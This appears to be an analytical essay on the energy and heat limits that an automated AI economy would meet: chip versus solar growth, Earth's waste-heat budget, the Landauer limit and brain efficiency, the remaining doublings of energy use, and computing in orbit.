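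### Whether chips could keep up with power

The next table shows how fast the stock of chips, measured in gigawatts, would have to grow to match different power supplies.

| Power supply | Doubling time | Chip growth needed each year |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary solar, built by robots | 13 months | 1.9-fold |
| Lightweight solar, with factories as heavy and slow to build as today's | 100 days | 13-fold |
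| Lightweight solar, with Binder's fastest factories | 16 days | About 7 million-fold |

A chip industry that doubled every year would grow slightly faster than ordinary solar power but much more slowly than either version of the lightweight system. Chips could keep up with the slower version only if its doubling time were almost four times as long as the table shows. Chip production is therefore more likely to grow more slowly than solar power once an automated economy can make its solar panels from thin film. If it has to keep using ordinary silicon panels, the two could grow at about the same pace.

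A shortage of advanced chips might not limit such an economy for long, because it could make simpler ones. One reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* suggested that EUV lithography might be hard to expand quickly but that production of less advanced chips might not be. Less advanced chips are a poor choice for AI today, partly because they use more electricity per calculation. That would matter less if power stations were multiplying faster than fabs. Memory makers would also have to manage without EUV. The simpler chips would use up the economy's spare power sooner.

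## Limits of energy and heat once both can expand quickly

Shulman expects energy to be the final limit mainly because the Earth receives a fixed amount of sunlight and can get rid of only so much heat, whereas chips can keep accumulating. How fast power stations can be built has little to do with his argument. Human energy use could double about 13 times before it equalled all the sunlight that reaches the planet, but waste heat would probably become a serious problem after five or six doublings. These limits are too distant to prevent very fast growth, but an economy that doubled every year would reach the heat limit in about six years.

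### Chips accumulate but power does not

Chips need a continuous supply of power even when no new ones are being made, because the electricity they use turns into heat too spread out to use again. The chips themselves can still be working after five years, and their owner can then recover the metals in them.

If the number of chips doubles every year, fabs have to add chips at a rate of 69 per cent of the stock a year. Once the stock stops growing, they only have to replace 20 per cent of it a year if each chip lasts five years. That would take less than a third of the fabs, and the rest could make more efficient chips to replace old ones early. Power stations, however, would have no spare capacity, because the whole stock would still need electricity.

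Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, distinguish fuel, which is a finite stock, from sunlight, which arrives at a steady rate. The largest stock of fuel is the deuterium in seawater, a form of hydrogen that fusion reactors could burn. They estimate that it holds enough energy for 25 billion years at today's rate of use, or nearly three million years at a rate equal to all the sunlight reaching Earth. The problem with fusion is therefore the heat from burning the fuel that fast, rather than the supply of fuel.

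### Shulman's sunlight budget

In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Shulman said that about 2 × 10^17 watts of sunlight reach the top of the atmosphere, while people use about 10^13. If people captured 5 or 10 per cent of the sunlight, each person could have a million watts. A human brain runs on 20 watts, so a million watts would power 50,000 computers as efficient as a brain, or 10,000 robots that each used 100 watts, as a human body does.

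The arithmetic holds up. Five per cent of 2 × 10^17 watts is 10^16 watts, or 1.25 million watts for each of 8 billion people. Nachtrieb and Smith give a more exact figure for sunlight, 173,500 terawatts (trillions of watts), which lowers the result to 1.08 million watts per person. They put human energy use at 20 terawatts, twice Shulman's round number. Shulman values the work of 50,000 brains at more than $50 billion a year. At $100 an hour around the clock, it would be $43.8 billion, so he rounded up a little.

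Collecting that much power would be harder than it looks from the percentages. By Binder's figures, covering all the world's land with his lightweight panels would supply about 6,000 terawatts, only 3.5 per cent of the sunlight. Shulman's budget therefore requires more efficient panels or panels at sea. He mentions cells that turn 40 or 50 per cent of sunlight into electricity, whereas Binder assumes 25 per cent. He also points out that most of the sunlight falls on the oceans and Antarctica.

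### Waste heat

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. The Earth loses heat by radiating it into space, and it radiates more when it is warmer, so any extra heat people release raises the planet's temperature until it radiates that heat too. Fission, fusion and fossil fuels all release energy that would otherwise have stayed in the fuel, so even a perfectly clean fusion reactor would warm the planet.

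Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, give a simple formula for the warming:

warming = T × [(1 + 4 × H / (0.7 × S))^(1/4) − 1]

T is the Earth's average surface temperature, about 288 degrees above absolute zero. H is the added heat per square metre of the Earth's surface, S is the strength of sunlight in space (1,361 watts per square metre), and 0.7 is the share of sunlight that the Earth absorbs. For small amounts of heat, the formula gives about 0.3°C of warming for each added watt per square metre.

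| Added heat (terawatts) | Compared with energy use today | Heat per square metre (watts) | Warming (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 times | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| 1,000 | 50 times | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| 10,000 | 500 times | 20 | 5.8 |
| 20,000 | 1,000 times | 39 | 11 |

Human energy use now adds about 0.04 watts per square metre, compared with 2.7 from greenhouse gases, so waste heat contributes little to warming so far. But the table probably understates the warming, because the formula leaves out the extra water vapour and melting ice that amplify it. Climate scientists' central estimate is that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air adds about 4 watts per square metre and eventually warms the planet by about 3°C, which is two and a half times as much warming per watt as the formula gives. On that basis, 1,000 terawatts of added heat would cause about 1.5°C of warming, in addition to any warming from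 greenhouse gases.

Solar power also heats the planet, although its energy would have reached the Earth anyway. As Balbi and Lingam explain, panels are usually darker than whatever they cover, so they reflect less sunlight back into space. Suppose 100 watts of sunlight fall on ground that reflects 30 of them. A panel in the same place might reflect only 10 and turn 25 into electricity. The Earth would absorb 20 more watts, or 0.8 watts of extra heat for each watt of electricity. A nuclear plant that turns a third of its heat into electricity releases 3 watts of heat for each watt of electricity. A limit of 1,000 terawatts of added heat would allow about 330 terawatts of nuclear electricity or 1,250 terawatts of solar.

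With these panels, Shulman's million watts per person would add 6,400 terawatts of heat. The simple formula gives 3.7°C of warming, and the true figure could be more than twice that. His budget therefore looks too generous if most of the panels are on land. Panels at sea would add much less heat, because open water already absorbs more than 90 per cent of sunlight. People could also cancel the warming by making the Earth reflect about 34 per cent of sunlight instead of 30, but nobody has tried anything like it at that scale.

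Shulman says that too many nuclear plants would eventually boil the oceans. He suggests that countries might share out rights to release heat, much as they negotiate over carbon emissions.

### How far efficiency could stretch the budget

Better chips would get more work from the same power and heat, but conventional computing has a minimum energy cost. When a computer erases a bit (a single 0 or 1), the information has to go somewhere, and it goes into the surroundings as heat. The Landauer limit is the least energy this can take:

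energy per erased bit = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per degree. At a room temperature of 300 degrees above absolute zero, the limit is 2.9 × 10^−21 joules, so a computer using one watt could erase at most 3.5 × 10^20 bits a second.

No practical chip could get close to the Landauer limit. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates that conventional chips could reach at most about 4.7 × 10^15 calculations per joule, roughly 200 times the efficiency of chips in 2023. A transistor needs ten to a few hundred times the Landauer limit to switch reliably, and a single 4-bit calculation takes between 30 and 3,000 switches. Chips also lose energy in their wires and through current that leaks from idle transistors. The estimate is rough, since the range for switching energy per calculation alone covers a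 factor of more than 3,000.

The next table compares this ceiling with the server from Binder's first post and with a brain that performs 10^15 operations a second. The brain figure is Joseph Carlsmith's best guess, which *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) also uses.

| | Operations per joule | Energy per operation, compared with erasing one bit | Brains' worth of calculation from a million watts |
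|---|---|---|---|
| Current AI server | 2.5 × 10^12 | 140 million times | 2,500 |
| Human brain | 5 × 10^13 | 7 million times | 50,000 |
| Ceiling for conventional chips | 4.7 × 10^15 | 74,000 times | 4.7 million |

The comparison overstates the room for improvement, because 4-bit calculations are simpler than most of those a server does now, and the ceiling leaves out cooling and other equipment. Still, a lot of improvement is possible. At the recent rate of 40 per cent a year, a 200-fold gain would take about 16 years. It would increase the supply of AI labour as much as seven or eight doublings of the power supply, without any extra heat.

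Reversible computing could in principle go further. A reversible chip would avoid erasing bits and recover most of the energy it used, so the Landauer limit would not apply in the same way. Ho and colleagues leave them out because such chips would need a substantially different design.

### How close the brain is to the limit

Shulman's figure of 50,000 brains per person assumes that computers are only as efficient as the brain. If the brain were close to the physical limit of efficiency, computers could not do much better, and further growth in AI would depend on more power. If it is far from the limit, the same power could support many more AI workers.

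The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that the brain is about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit. He attributes this to nerve cells having to pump thousands of ions back across their membranes before they can fire again.

Jacob Cannell disagrees. In his essay *Brain Efficiency*, he notes that a system needs a large enough energy barrier to stop random noise from flipping its bits, so the Landauer limit as usually stated is too low for a working computer. In a passage quoted in the reply *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, he adds that a synapse, the connection between two nerve cells, does something more like a multiplication than the flip of a switch. That takes far more energy, and sending signals takes more still. Cannell accepts that reversible computers could eventually beat the brain, so his claim concerns only conventional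 computing.

Physicists whom Carlsmith consulted for his report on the brain were closer to Yudkowsky's view. Jess Riedel thought it very unlikely that the brain computes anywhere near the Landauer limit (Open Philanthropy, *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020*, 2020). Biological systems can use gradients of billions of molecules to communicate about five bits, for example. David Wolpert similarly said that a nerve cell uses very complicated machinery to send a single bit along a nerve fibre (Open Philanthropy, *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert January 23 2020*, 2020).

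In a report for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Carlsmith used the Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, to set an upper bound on the brain's computation. At that limit, the brain's 20 watts could erase about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. Wolpert expected this method to overestimate the brain's computation substantially, since it assumes that the brain wastes no energy.

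Much of the disagreement comes from what each side compares the brain with. If the brain performs 10^15 operations a second, each one takes seven million times the energy of erasing a bit, which fits Yudkowsky's view. But at that rate the brain would be only about 94 times less efficient than the best conventional chip that Ho and colleagues think possible, which is much closer to Cannell's view. The result also depends on how much useful calculation the brain does. At 10^17 operations a second, it would be as efficient as that chip, and at 10^13 it would be nearly 10,000 times less efficient.

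Even a brain that did each operation efficiently might do many unnecessary ones. Engineers can often remove a large part of an artificial neural network without changing its behaviour much, and the same may be true of the brain's network of nerve cells. Shulman's figure of 50,000 is therefore more likely to be too low than too high for a given supply of power.

### How many doublings are left

Raising energy use from 20 terawatts to all the sunlight that reaches Earth means multiplying it by about 8,700, which takes 13.1 doublings. The table also shows the two lower limits and how long growth of 30 per cent a year would take to reach each limit.

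| Limit | Doublings | Growing 30% a year | Doubling every year | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 terawatts of heat | 5.6 | 15 years | 5.6 years | 5.6 months |
| A million watts per person | 8.6 | 23 years | 8.6 years | 8.6 months |
| All sunlight reaching Earth | 13.1 | 35 years | 13.1 years | 13.1 months |

The exact height of a limit makes little difference to when a fast-growing economy reaches it. If the Earth could tolerate twice as much heat, an economy that doubled every year would reach the limit just one year later. Even the 200-fold gain in chip efficiency would give an economy that doubled every month less than eight extra months. Growth at the 16-day doubling time of Binder's lightweight solar power system would reach the 1,000-terawatt heat limit in only about three months.

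Erdil and Besiroglu define explosive growth as output growing by at least 30 per cent in a year, and they think physical limits are very unlikely to prevent it this century. They say people use only about 0.01 per cent of the energy reaching Earth. Other figures in their paper imply 0.1 per cent, because their estimate of sunlight is about a quarter of that in other sources and their estimate of energy use is about twice as high. The lower percentage is correct, but even with the higher one they find room for energy use to grow about a thousandfold.

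Erdil and Besiroglu also think the Earth could support 10^40 operations a year, enough to simulate 10^17 workers. With the best conventional chips, that would take nearly 40 per cent of all sunlight, which would make the planet uninhabitable. With Shulman's 5 per cent of sunlight, such chips could perform about 10^39 operations a year, enough for 10^16 workers by the same figures. This lower figure is still more than a million workers for each person alive, so it doesn't weaken their conclusion that explosive growth could begin. The table suggests that growth of 30 per cent a year could last a few decades on Earth.

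Using similar arithmetic, Nachtrieb and Smith calculate that if energy use grew by 15 per cent a year, as electricity use by data centres has recently, then after about 60 years it would equal all the sunlight reaching Earth. After 67 years, waste heat would make the planet's surface hot enough to boil water.

Their dates are too early because they apply AI's growth rate to all human energy use, and data centres account for only about 0.3 per cent of that. If data centres alone grew by 15 per cent a year, their demand would take about a century to match the sunlight. But people would have to stop adding heat long before the oceans boiled. In their computer simulation, supply keeps up with demand until the deuterium runs out in 2200, although by their own formulas the oceans would have boiled about 80 years earlier.

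The calculation is useful mainly for showing that the growth rate matters much more than the size of the resource. An economy in which machines built machines could grow far faster than 15 per cent a year, and if it did, it would reach the same limits within years.

### Computing in space

Nachtrieb and Smith see space as the next step once energy use outgrows the Earth. Smith works for Blue Origin, a rocket company that would benefit if they are right, but Shulman reaches the same conclusion. He says the rest of the solar system offers about two billion times as much solar energy and capacity to shed heat as the Earth does, which would allow another 31 doublings. An AI in orbit could send drug designs or software back to Earth while its waste heat went directly into space. Beaming the power down instead would not avoid the Earth's heat limit, because the power would still turn into heat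 here.

Space has practical advantages too. A panel with 25 per cent efficiency in constant sunlight would produce 340 watts per square metre, compared with an average of 40 for Binder's panel on the ground. It would also need no batteries for the night. One gigawatt would take about 3 square kilometres of panels, plus about 1.1 square kilometres of room-temperature radiators to shed the heat. Elon Musk also says that companies may not be able to get permits for hundreds of gigawatts on Earth. According to Nachtrieb and Smith, his company SpaceX has already applied for permission to launch a constellation of AI data centres.

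Patel doubts that any of this will matter before 2030. Power is almost free in orbit, but it is only a small part of the cost of AI computing, and he thinks companies can still find enough land and permits in places such as Texas. Chips are the scarce resource, and moving them to space would not produce more.

Putting chips in space would also waste some of their working lives. Technicians have to reseat or send back about 15 per cent of Nvidia's Blackwell chips after installation. Musk argues that chips seldom fail after an initial period, so a company could test them on the ground first. Patel replies that testing, dismantling, launching and restarting them would take months. A six-month delay would use up a tenth of a five-year working life, at a time when computing is especially valuable.

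Connecting the chips would also be harder in orbit, because satellites would have to exchange data through lasers that cost more than the mass-produced ones in data centres. Even the data-centre lasers need frequent cleaning and replugging. On Earth, better cooling might let a company run twice as much power through each chip and get perhaps 20 per cent more work from it, but Patel thinks removing so much heat from a small area would be much harder in orbit.

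These are good reasons to keep scarce chips on the ground, but they would matter much less if automated fabs made chips plentiful. Patel thinks chip production might catch up with demand by about 2035, and he expects that computing in space will eventually be a large improvement as land and energy on Earth run short.

By then, the scale of the task could be a bigger obstacle than repairs. An economy that had reached 1,000 terawatts and was still doubling every year would have to put another 1,000 terawatts of panels into orbit the next year. Even with film as light as Binder's, at 100 grams per square metre, the panels alone would weigh about 300 million tonnes. Rockets carrying 100 tonnes each would need to make about 8,000 flights a day. Growth at that pace would probably require factories that use material from the Moon and asteroids, where Shulman imagines self-copying robots working.
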